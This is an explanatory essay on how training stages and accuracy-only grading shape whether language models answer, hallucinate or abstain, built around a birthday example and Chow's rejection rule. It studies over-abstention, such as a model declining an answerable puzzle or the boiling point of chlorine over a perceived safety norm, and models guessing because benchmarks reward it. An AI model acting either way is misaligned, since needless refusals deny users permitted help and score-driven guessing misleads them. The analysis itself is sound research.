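# Teaching language models to abstain only when they cannot answer

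## How models are trained to answer or decline

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When asked a factual question, it may answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain. Abstaining here means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or "Unknown" or by refusing. Developers want models to abstain sometimes, because a fluent false answer, called a hallucination, can mislead the user. They don't want models to abstain too often, because a model that declines every question is useless even though it makes no errors.

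Matching a model's abstention to its ability is difficult. A model may decline a question because it is unlikely to answer correctly, but it may also decline one it would have answered correctly because the prompt or a habit from training makes declining look acceptable. Both replies can have the same wording. Whether training can match abstention to ability depends on what information is available for scoring replies, which varies considerably between stages of training.

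*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives three reasons for a model to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. The concern here is factual questions with a definite answer, for which the relevant reason is lack of knowledge.

The question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" will serve as the example for every stage. Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his colleagues put it to DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They asked for a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

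### Pretraining

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. Lowering this loss brings the model's predictions closer to the distribution of the text. The training data at this stage consists of documents rather than prompts and graded replies, so the nearest thing to a correct answer is the document's next token. The result is called a base model.

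Pretraining text contains "I don't know" because people write it. Kalai and colleagues include "I don't know Zdan's birthday" among their examples of valid text, next to sentences that give other people's birthdays. But such a sentence records what its writer did not know, which has no bearing on what the model will later be able to answer. A model can learn from this text how often people decline to answer and in what contexts. It is unclear how much this affects later behaviour, and Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining when they surveyed the literature in 2024.

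One might expect that a cleaner corpus with more admissions of ignorance in it would cure hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published, argue that it would not. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of plausible false statements and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid ones, abstentions included. Count the model as labelling a statement "valid" whenever it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then test these labels on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half from random errors, and write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

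$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make it small. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, no classifier can distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is large, while $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny, with two valid replies (the date and "I don't know") against 364 errors. The model will therefore produce false dates even though "I don't know" is a valid reply. The paper also shows that, in a stylised setting, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once,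 a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The result applies to base models that predict text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and printed "I don't know" for everything else, but it would predict text poorly. The later stages of training can give up some accuracy in predicting text, and any improvement in abstention has to come from them.

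### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the replies they want the model to give, and developers train the model to imitate those replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company hired about 40 contractors to label its data and used their example replies in a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts.

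The demonstrator writes the reply to a prompt from what she knows or can find. She does not need to see any attempt by the model, so she has no particular reason to know what it can answer. If she looks up Kalai's birthday and writes down the date, the model learns to produce that date, and perhaps also to answer other birthday questions with a date even when it does not know one. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on material absent from pretraining raised the risk of hallucination, which fits this account. If she cannot find the date and writes "I don't know", but the base model had learned it from a web page, fine-tuning teaches the model to withhold an answer it had.

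Developers can also add abstentions deliberately. Wen and colleagues describe a fine-tuning dataset by Yang and co-authors (2023) in which "I don't know" replaces the model's wrong or uncertain replies. This requires a record of which questions the model answers correctly, which ordinary demonstrations do not provide.

### Preference optimisation

Developers moved from demonstrations to comparisons because judging replies is easier than writing them, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and an annotator, either a person or another model, picks the better one. The recorded choices form the preference data. In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked several outputs at a time for about 33,000 prompts.

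The annotator sees the prompt and the competing replies. She usually isn't given a correct answer, though she may look for one. If the model writes a reasoning trace (the working that precedes its final answer), she sees it only when the developer chooses to display it. The training algorithm receives only the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

To turn choices into a training signal, developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

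$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and they fit it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If it scores "I don't know" at 1.5 and "15 June" at 0.5, it predicts that annotators will prefer the abstention about 73% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a given prompt changes no prediction. The score of an abstention is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

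Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well, with a charge, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum of this trade-off. For the birthday question, dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for the other leaves

$$\frac{\pi(\text{IDK}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{date}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{IDK}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{date}\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,\text{IDK})-r(x,\text{date})}{\beta}\right),$$

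where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one, and IDK stands for "I don't know". With a score gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of abstaining by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that almost never abstained at the start may still seldom do so afterwards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same relation in reverse, expressing the score gap between two replies as $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds from training. It substitutes this expression for the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly to predict the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

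An "I don't know" response enters preference data when the model happens to generate one as a candidate or a developer writes one into a pair. Its effect depends on whether it is preferred over the other response. Wen and colleagues report that preference training can reduce excessive abstention, but can also cause it when the data favour declining or the reward model puts too much weight on safety. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

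An annotator who does not know Kalai's birthday must still choose between "15 June" and "I don't know", and her choice may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded choices do not, because people asked for a judgment will give one whether or not they hold a view. They found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgments were about values, and the paper accepts that annotators can have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better. Judging a date is probably one of these easier cases if the annotator can look it up, but it may not be if she doesn't. Whether she can tell why the model abstained is a separate problem.

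### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For questions with a known answer, a developer can replace the annotator with a program. The program extracts the final answer from the model's reply and sets the reward by comparing it with the stored answer. Training then makes replies with higher rewards more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the standard version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

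Here the grader has the correct answer, which the annotator in a preference comparison usually lacks, and it uses little else. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments, the model put its reasoning and its final answer in separately marked parts of the reply, and a program checked the format and scored the answer. Under this kind of reward, a trace that ends in an admitted guess of 15 June earns the same as one that soundly derives that date.

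The stored answers contain no abstentions, so "I don't know" appears in training only if the model generates it, for instance because the prompt allows it. It then earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues used this rule to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles in which the solver must work out who is lying. Although the prompt permitted "I don't know", the trained model almost never used it and answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly. This is one small model on one artificial task, but the result is what one would expect when a guess can earn more than 0 and an abstention cannot. Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers.

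### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The same arithmetic governs most of the tests by which developers compare finished models, and Kalai and colleagues make it their explanation of why hallucination survives all this training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it had to give one. When a test awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the expected scores are

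$$\begin{aligned}
\text{answer:}\quad & p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p\\
\text{abstain:}\quad & 0
\end{aligned}$$

When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the probability $p$ of being correct is above zero. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date. Over a thousand such questions, it would score about three points and give about 997 false answers, while a model that always abstained would score zero. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes, because some reply must be correct and so at least one definite answer has a positive chance of scoring.

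They then looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade real user conversations on a ten-point scale. Its rubric still seems to give an unhelpful "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing hallucinations a 5 or 6.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues show how this affects a ranking. They ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

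| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is the more accurate model, but it gives more than three times as many false answers. The paper also reports a test of a safeguard on four larger models, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it also cut the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, as calculated from the published scores.

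It is harder to say how far this explains the behaviour of actual models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the accuracy rule directly as the training signal, whereas a benchmark influences training indirectly, when developers use its scores to choose data, methods and models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, accordingly makes the modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that developers can resist this pressure, since OpenAI released it even though it declined nearly two thirds of SimpleQA's questions and scored lower as a result.

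GPT-5-mini also abstained selectively. When the researchers added a line to each question stating that abstaining would earn nothing, it declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Assuming its earlier answers stayed the same, it got roughly 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer before.

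## What it means to abstain because one cannot answer

Most of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong, which is roughly the behaviour developers want. Judging a particular abstention this way requires defining what counts as being able to answer and setting aside other reasons a model may have for declining.

### Three grounds for declining

A user asks a model to fix an error in a program but forgets to attach the program. No model could do this, because the request lacks the information needed for a correct reply. Another user asks for Kalai's birthday, which has a correct answer, but the model may not have learned it. A third asks for a private person's home address, which the model may know but should withhold. The model could reply "I can't help with that" to all three.

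In their survey, Wen and colleagues score each ground for abstaining between 0 and 1. The score $a(x)$ is the degree to which the request $x$ has an answer, $c(x,y)$ is the model's confidence in its reply $y$, and $h$ is how well the request and the reply agree with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all of them are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a function to combine the scores into a single degree of abstention. If that function is one minus the average, a birthday question with scores of 1, 0.2 and 1 and an address question with scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 both get 0.27, so the combined number doesn't show whether the obstacle was ignorance or harm.

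*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals differently. It sorts refusals from public fine-tuning and preference-training datasets into 16 categories under two headings, "cannot" and "should not". "Cannot" covers both the missing program and the unknown birthday. The table below compares some of the categories with the three scores.

| Ground | Score | Refusal categories | Would a more capable model answer? |
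|---|---|---|---|
| The question has no determinable answer | $a(x)$ | Cannot: invalid premise, missing context, unknown information | No |
| This model cannot answer it | $c(x,y)$ | Cannot: skills, training data limits, knowledge cutoff, modalities | Often |
| The model should not answer, or wrongly thinks so | $h$ | Should not: privacy, legal compliance, information hazards | Ability is not the obstacle |

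"Unknown information" is hard to classify because it includes both future events and whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. A more capable model might settle the conjecture, so it fits better with questions this model cannot answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025), a benchmark of when models decline to answer, also merges the same two grounds. It uses a language model as a judge, with instructions that describe appropriate abstention on unanswerable questions as recognising that "the answer is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge". This is good enough for detecting an abstention, but the resulting label does not show whether the model lacked an answer that others have.

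### How refusals in training data divide

The ground for a refusal is often unclear. When von Recum and colleagues had four people label 501 refusals independently, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more categories between them. Labels were more uniform across the 8,650 refusals the researchers collected, where 72.4% received one category and 25.5% received two. But GPT-4o had proposed a category for each of these before a person checked it, which may have discouraged people from adding more. The four people who labeled independently did not see GPT-4o's suggestions.

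The researchers had picked these 501 for variety, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to sort. They attribute much of the disagreement to refusals that state no reason, which left the labellers to infer one from the request. Some categories are also hard to separate even when the reply is clear. For example, a labeller would need to search a pretraining corpus to tell a gap in the training data from an event after the knowledge cutoff, and developers mostly keep these corpora private.

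Some refusals also have more than one reason, each sufficient on its own. A text-only model that declines to draw a pornographic picture is unable to draw it, and many content policies would also forbid it. If the model were given an image generator, it could draw the picture, but the policy would still apply. A label that records only "cannot" would then be a poor guide to how the model should behave.

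### Correct answers and answerable questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), a model's confidence gave some indication of whether its answer was correct, but it barely distinguished questions the model got wrong from questions nobody could answer. A model that declined whenever its confidence was low would therefore treat the two much alike. Wagner tested five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark, and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. For the smallest model, mean confidence in standardised units was 0.77 on the answerable questions it got right, −0.23 on those it got wrong and −0.05 on the unanswerable ones.

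This need not matter if the model only has to decide whether to reply, since it should abstain on both low-confidence groups. But the user needs to know whether to look for a missing fact elsewhere or change an unanswerable question. Confidence also failed as a guide to whether to reply when Wagner tested it on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. He trained classifiers to pick out these false-premise questions from the models' confidence. The probability that they ranked a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one was between 0.50 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.50. A model that declined only when unconfident would therefore answer both kinds of question about equally often.

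These models are small and answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable SelfAware questions correctly, so larger models may do better. Whether a model's internal activity separates the grounds more clearly than its confidence does is a separate question. Wagner also points out that the SelfAware labels record whether a question has a determinate answer, not whether a particular model is competent to give it, which has to be measured on the model itself.

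### Deriving the threshold

A model's forced accuracy, $p$, is its chance of being right when it has to answer. Abstention is capability-bounded when the model declines a question with a determinable answer because $p$ is below a threshold $t$. Abstention is compliant when the model could have answered but declines because the prompt, or a norm it perceives, invites it to.

The threshold follows from what each outcome is worth. Let a correct answer earn $R_c$, a wrong one $R_w$ and an abstention $R_a$, with $R_c$ greater than $R_w$. Answering has the higher expected value when

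$$p\,R_c + (1-p)\,R_w > R_a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > t = \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, this becomes $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Take a question on which the model has a forced accuracy of 0.6:

| Wrong-answer penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
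| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The first row is the accuracy scoring that most benchmarks use.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to derive the best recognition system. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule for rejecting a case, now known as Chow's rule. In its usual form, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$ and a correct answer has no loss, and the system should reject when its most probable answer has a probability of $1-c$ or less. With $c = 0.2$, it answers only when that probability is above 0.8. Putting those losses into the formula above, as $R_c = 0$, $R_w = -1$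 and $R_a = -0.2$, also gives $t = 0.8$, and so does a penalty of $\lambda = 4$. More generally, Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that any two sets of payoffs with the same threshold rank models in the same order.

Applying the rule requires knowing only whether $p$ is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A training signal therefore doesn't need to measure $p$ precisely for questions that are clearly easy or clearly hopeless.

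The choice of threshold depends on the use, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm and a wrong drug dose may do a great deal. The formal statement of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that a model trained with a fixed set of rewards cannot adapt to users who want different levels of caution. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold $t$ in the question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the formula for $t$ solved for the penalty.

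Ravikumar's rescoring of published SimpleQA results illustrates how much the threshold matters. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview answered 42.7% of the questions correctly and 48.1% wrongly. At a threshold of 0.5 it scores −5.4, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by declining every question. At a threshold of 0.4, where a wrong answer loses two thirds of a point, the same answers would score about +10.6.

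### Single abstentions and patterns of abstention

The term "capability-bounded abstention" comes from Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They apply it to individual abstentions in training data and contrast these with Abstention Inflation, their name for the extra abstention that appears when a prompt offers "Unknown" as an option on answerable questions. The threshold specifies how unreliable a model must be before a question counts as beyond its ability, which they leave undefined.

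They use "undifferentiated" to describe a model's behaviour over many questions, not a single reply. Abstention is undifferentiated when the model declines some questions that it cannot answer and some that it can, and neither its training nor an observer separates the two. In response to the charge that criticising a safety feature is dangerous, they write that they object only to this kind of abstention, and that they want to keep the model's habit of choosing "Unknown" when the facts don't settle the answer.

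An abstention is capability-bounded only if the model abstains because it cannot answer. A model that declines every question will decline those on which its forced accuracy $p$ is below the threshold, but none of these abstentions is capability-bounded, since it would have declined however able it was. A low $p$ on one declined question shows that abstaining was the better choice, but not why the model abstained. Establishing the reason requires comparing questions to see whether the model abstains less often as $p$ rises.

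### Hard cases

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 out of 10 attempts. Its estimated forced accuracy is 0.3, so it should decline if the threshold is 0.5 and answer if it is 0.25. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A model with a true $p$ of 0.5 would get three or fewer right about 17% of the time.

The estimate also depends on how the system chooses its answer. If the seven wrong attempts all differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did, a system that takes the most common of the ten answers would be right. If the seven agree, it would be wrong. A developer can also make the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it gives practically the same answer each time. Its forced accuracy on that question is then close to either 0 or 1. A value of $p$ therefore means little without the procedure that produced it.

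A model that knows nothing still gets half of true/false questions right on average. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or less, guessing doesn't lose points on average, so ignorance alone justifies abstaining only when the threshold is above 0.5. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option from true/false questions that models had declined, the models got about 66% of them right. The researchers suppose that the models knew a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. Then $0.66 = \alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\alpha = 0.32$.

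Real models may not simply know some answers and guess the rest, but the 32% figure doesn't depend on that assumption if the threshold is 0.5. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which $p$ is above 0.5. Those questions contribute at most 1 each to the average and the others at most 0.5, so an average of 0.66 requires $s$ to be at least 0.32. This argument fails at a threshold of 0.75, because $p$ might be 0.66 on every question, and the model would then be right to decline them all. Whether these abstentions were mistakes therefore depends partly on a penalty that nobody had told the models about.

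A model's ability to answer also depends on the effort and tools it is allowed to use. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give only the number. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 replied 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. It would probably have done better if the prompt had let it spell out the word first. Tools can make an even larger difference. In an example from Ravikumar, a model is asked for the current time in a named village but has no tool for finding it, though it could answer easily with access to a clock. Ravikumar treats this as a limit of the environment, distinct from a fact the model happens not to know.

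It seems best to measure $p$ with the prompt, tools and reasoning budget that the model had when it declined. A model that stops after two steps of a proof, with ample budget left to finish it, could have answered. But if a grader marks down an abstention made under a tight limit because the model succeeds when allowed to reason at length, it penalises the model for lacking resources. Ling and colleagues' reruns have a mild form of this problem, because besides removing the "Unknown" option, the new prompt also included an instruction to pay more attention.

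A model may also be confidently wrong. Its forced accuracy is then low and it ought to abstain, but its own estimate gives it no reason to. Wen and colleagues ask a system to abstain if the model is insufficiently confident or likely to be wrong, and here only the second condition holds. Disagreement between repeated attempts may reveal the error, as with the three birthdays, but repeating the question would help less if the model gave the same wrong number every time. A grader with the stored answer can detect the error in either case.

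The reverse mistake is underconfidence, where a model declines a question it would have answered correctly because it underestimates its ability. This abstention is not compliant, because no prompt or norm invited it, and it is not capability-bounded, because $p$ was above the threshold. Correcting it requires better estimates of ability, whereas correcting compliant abstention requires making the model less responsive to the invitation to abstain.

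### Questions a model can answer but should not

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and the model would answer correctly 95% of the time. Forced accuracy is above almost any threshold, so a refusal is not capability-bounded. Refusing is still right because the harm comes from the answer being correct. Let a correct answer be worth −10, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. The expected value of answering is $-10p-(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ and falls as the model becomes more capable. Chow's rule does not apply because it assumes that a correct answer is worth more than a wrong one.

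A training signal based only on forced accuracy would count a safety refusal as unnecessary whenever the model could answer the question, and would train the model out of it. Ravikumar therefore keeps safety refusals out of his proposed scoring of abstention and leaves them to safety benchmarks. Doing the same in training would require identifying hazardous requests before applying the threshold. Public data may offer little help with the most serious ones, since von Recum and colleagues found no refusals of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the datasets they searched.

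Developers also cannot exempt every refusal that appeals to safety. Ling and colleagues describe compliant abstention as choosing "Unknown" to satisfy "a perceived safety norm", and a model can perceive a norm where none applies. For example, it might decline to give the boiling point of chlorine because the word suggests poison gas. That refusal may have the same wording as the one about the nerve agent and a similarly high forced accuracy. To discourage the chlorine refusal and keep the other, a grader has to judge whether the request is hazardous, which cannot be determined by measuring $p$.

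## The argument that annotators cannot see why a model abstained

Ling and colleagues blame Abstention Inflation partly on preference data. Annotators do not see the reasoning that led a model to abstain, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacked the answer from one that had it and chose "Unknown" to comply with a perceived norm. Both replies look safe and compliant, and according to the paper they receive "the same positive signal". The argument is spread over two appendices, and it runs roughly as follows:

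1. An annotator sees a model's reply but not what caused it.
2. A capability-bounded abstention and a compliant one therefore look the same to her.
3. She approves of both.
4. Equal approval trains the model equally towards both.
5. Preference training therefore cannot teach a model to abstain only when it cannot answer.

The paper does not study annotators, so its claims about what they see and approve of are assumptions. The main text and the appendix also describe the annotators' confusion differently. In the main text, annotators cannot tell whether the model abstained because a question is unanswerable or because it is too difficult. They may still reward the right decision, since the model should often abstain in both cases. The confusion described in the appendix is the more serious problem for training, because there the model could have answered one of the questions.

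The argument also does not fit well with the paper's own results for Olmo-3, an open model, which point to supervised fine-tuning as the main cause of Abstention Inflation. Nobody compares replies at that stage. An older argument about demonstrations fits that stage better.

### Demonstrators do not know what the model knows

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led a team working on ChatGPT, argued in a lecture at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination. In The Decoder's account of his argument, a pretrained network holds something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that operates on this graph. If the network already holds the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to report a fact it holds. But if a demonstration names the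 spin-off film about Han Solo, which the network has never encountered, it teaches the network to answer even when it doesn't hold the relevant fact.

The person writing a demonstration usually can't tell whether the model can answer the question. Schulman thought the same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's replies would hallucinate more, because it would learn to attempt questions that only the larger model could answer correctly.

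Leo Gao gives a more general account in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post from the time of GPT-3. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce expert demonstrations. Suppose the expert has looked up Kalai's birthday and the model sees only the question. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the reply and $h$ for the information that only the expert had. A model that imitates her perfectly, given what it can see, produces replies with probability

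$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x).$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as if it had been observed. The model picks a date and states it as confidently as the expert did. Gao points out that nothing in the reply shows that information was missing. The hidden information can also be the expert's skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the expert will learn to use a calculator as rarely as she did.

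The opposite error occurs when the model knows more than the expert, because it learns to act on her knowledge and ignore its own. Suppose she knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions on some topic and abstains by writing "I don't know" for the rest. If the model cannot tell which ones she knew, it learns to abstain on a share $1-k$ of the questions, whatever its own accuracy $p$ when forced to answer. With $k=0.9$ and $p=0.2$, it gives a false answer to 72% of the questions. With $k=0.3$ and $p=0.9$, it withholds a correct answer to 63% of them.

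These figures assume that what she knows is unrelated to what the model knows. In practice the two are related, since both she and the model are less likely to know a fact that few documents mention. Imitation may therefore teach the model to abstain roughly when it can't answer, but the link weakens if demonstrators can search the web and the model can't.

Schulman and Gao both sought a remedy in reinforcement learning. Schulman thought that demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, and that feedback on its own replies could teach it when. Gao argued that an overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one, but warned that a poorly chosen reward causes its own errors. Ling and colleagues are more pessimistic because they extend the objection from demonstrations to feedback. Whether their argument succeeds depends on what annotators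 approve of and what they can observe.

### How annotators rate uncertainty

Most of the evidence suggests that annotators disapprove of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", in four public preference datasets. They appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones, and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so annotators did not favour certainty as such.

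A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger gap. The researchers had it score short replies to questions about capital cities, using phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82 and replies expressing uncertainty −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, they imply that annotators would choose the plain reply over the uncertain one more than 99% of the time. The annotators' bias was slight, so the reward model may have exaggerated it, although short replies about capitals differ considerably from the texts it was trained on.

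It is unclear how much of the bias is due to wording. An annotator may reject an uncertain text because it is also less informative or less accurate, and the counts do not separate these reasons. One of the four datasets also appears, from its name, to be synthetic. More importantly, the study concerns hedged answers, which still give the user something to check. An annotator might rate a bare "I don't know" lower for being unhelpful or higher for being safe.

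Later papers also assume that annotators dislike abstention. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency and confidence and penalise restraint, so models learn to assert by default. Mohamadi and colleagues write that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. Zhou and colleagues' counts are still more direct evidence of what raters do than these claims, but those counts come from datasets available in 2023, and developers may have changed their instructions to annotators since then. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of SimpleQA's questions, so its training as a whole cannot have penalised abstention heavily.

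People can learn to use a model's expressed uncertainty well when they find out whether its answers are right. Zhou and colleagues had 25 participants answer 50 questions about obscure capitals with the help of an AI agent. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look the answer up earned nothing. The agent expressed certainty when it was right and uncertainty when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds with feedback, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the uncertain ones. An annotator who never finds out whether the answer was right cannot learn in this way how reliable a model's uncertainty is.

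The claim that annotators approve of both kinds of abstention therefore lacks support as a general rule. It may hold where instructions favour caution, since Wen and colleagues reported that preference data that favour declining can cause excessive abstention. But Ling and colleagues rely on the claim to explain why models abstain too much. They also cite *AbstentionBench*, which found that reasoning-focused training made models abstain too little on unanswerable questions, and they attribute both errors to training signals that cannot separate the reasons for abstaining. Such a signal could cause either error, depending on how graders score abstentions relative to answers.

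### What a comparison shows about ability

Ling and colleagues are right that an annotator usually cannot see why a model abstained. But she can see the question, and she would probably reject "I don't know" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Her approval can therefore depend on how easy the question looks.

How hard a question looks is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer it. In one of the logic puzzles that Ling and colleagues used to test models, the model has to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts about greenbottles, eccentrics and adventures. GPT-5.4-nano proved that it does by combining five of the facts, but replied "Unknown" to the same puzzle when the prompt offered that option. The puzzle is neither obviously easy nor obviously hopeless. An annotator could work through the proof and tell that "True" was the better reply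 without knowing why the model had declined. The model's reasoning trace might even mislead her, since it contains the false claim that the required fact was missing.

The competing reply is the other source of information. If the same model wrote it, it is a sample of what the model says when it does answer, and an annotator who can check it learns whether that attempt was correct. A single attempt gives a poor estimate of $p$, but training combines many comparisons.

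Suppose the annotator prefers a correct answer to an abstention with probability $c$, and an abstention to a wrong answer with probability $w$. On a question with forced accuracy $p$, the abstention wins a comparison with probability

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)w \;=\; w-p\,(c+w-1).$$

If annotators prefer a correct answer to an abstention with probability $c=0.9$, and an abstention to a wrong answer with probability $w=0.7$, the abstention wins 58% of comparisons when the model's chance of answering correctly is $p=0.2$ and 16% when $p=0.9$. The annotators' choices therefore depend on how likely the model is to answer correctly, even though the annotators never learn why it abstained.

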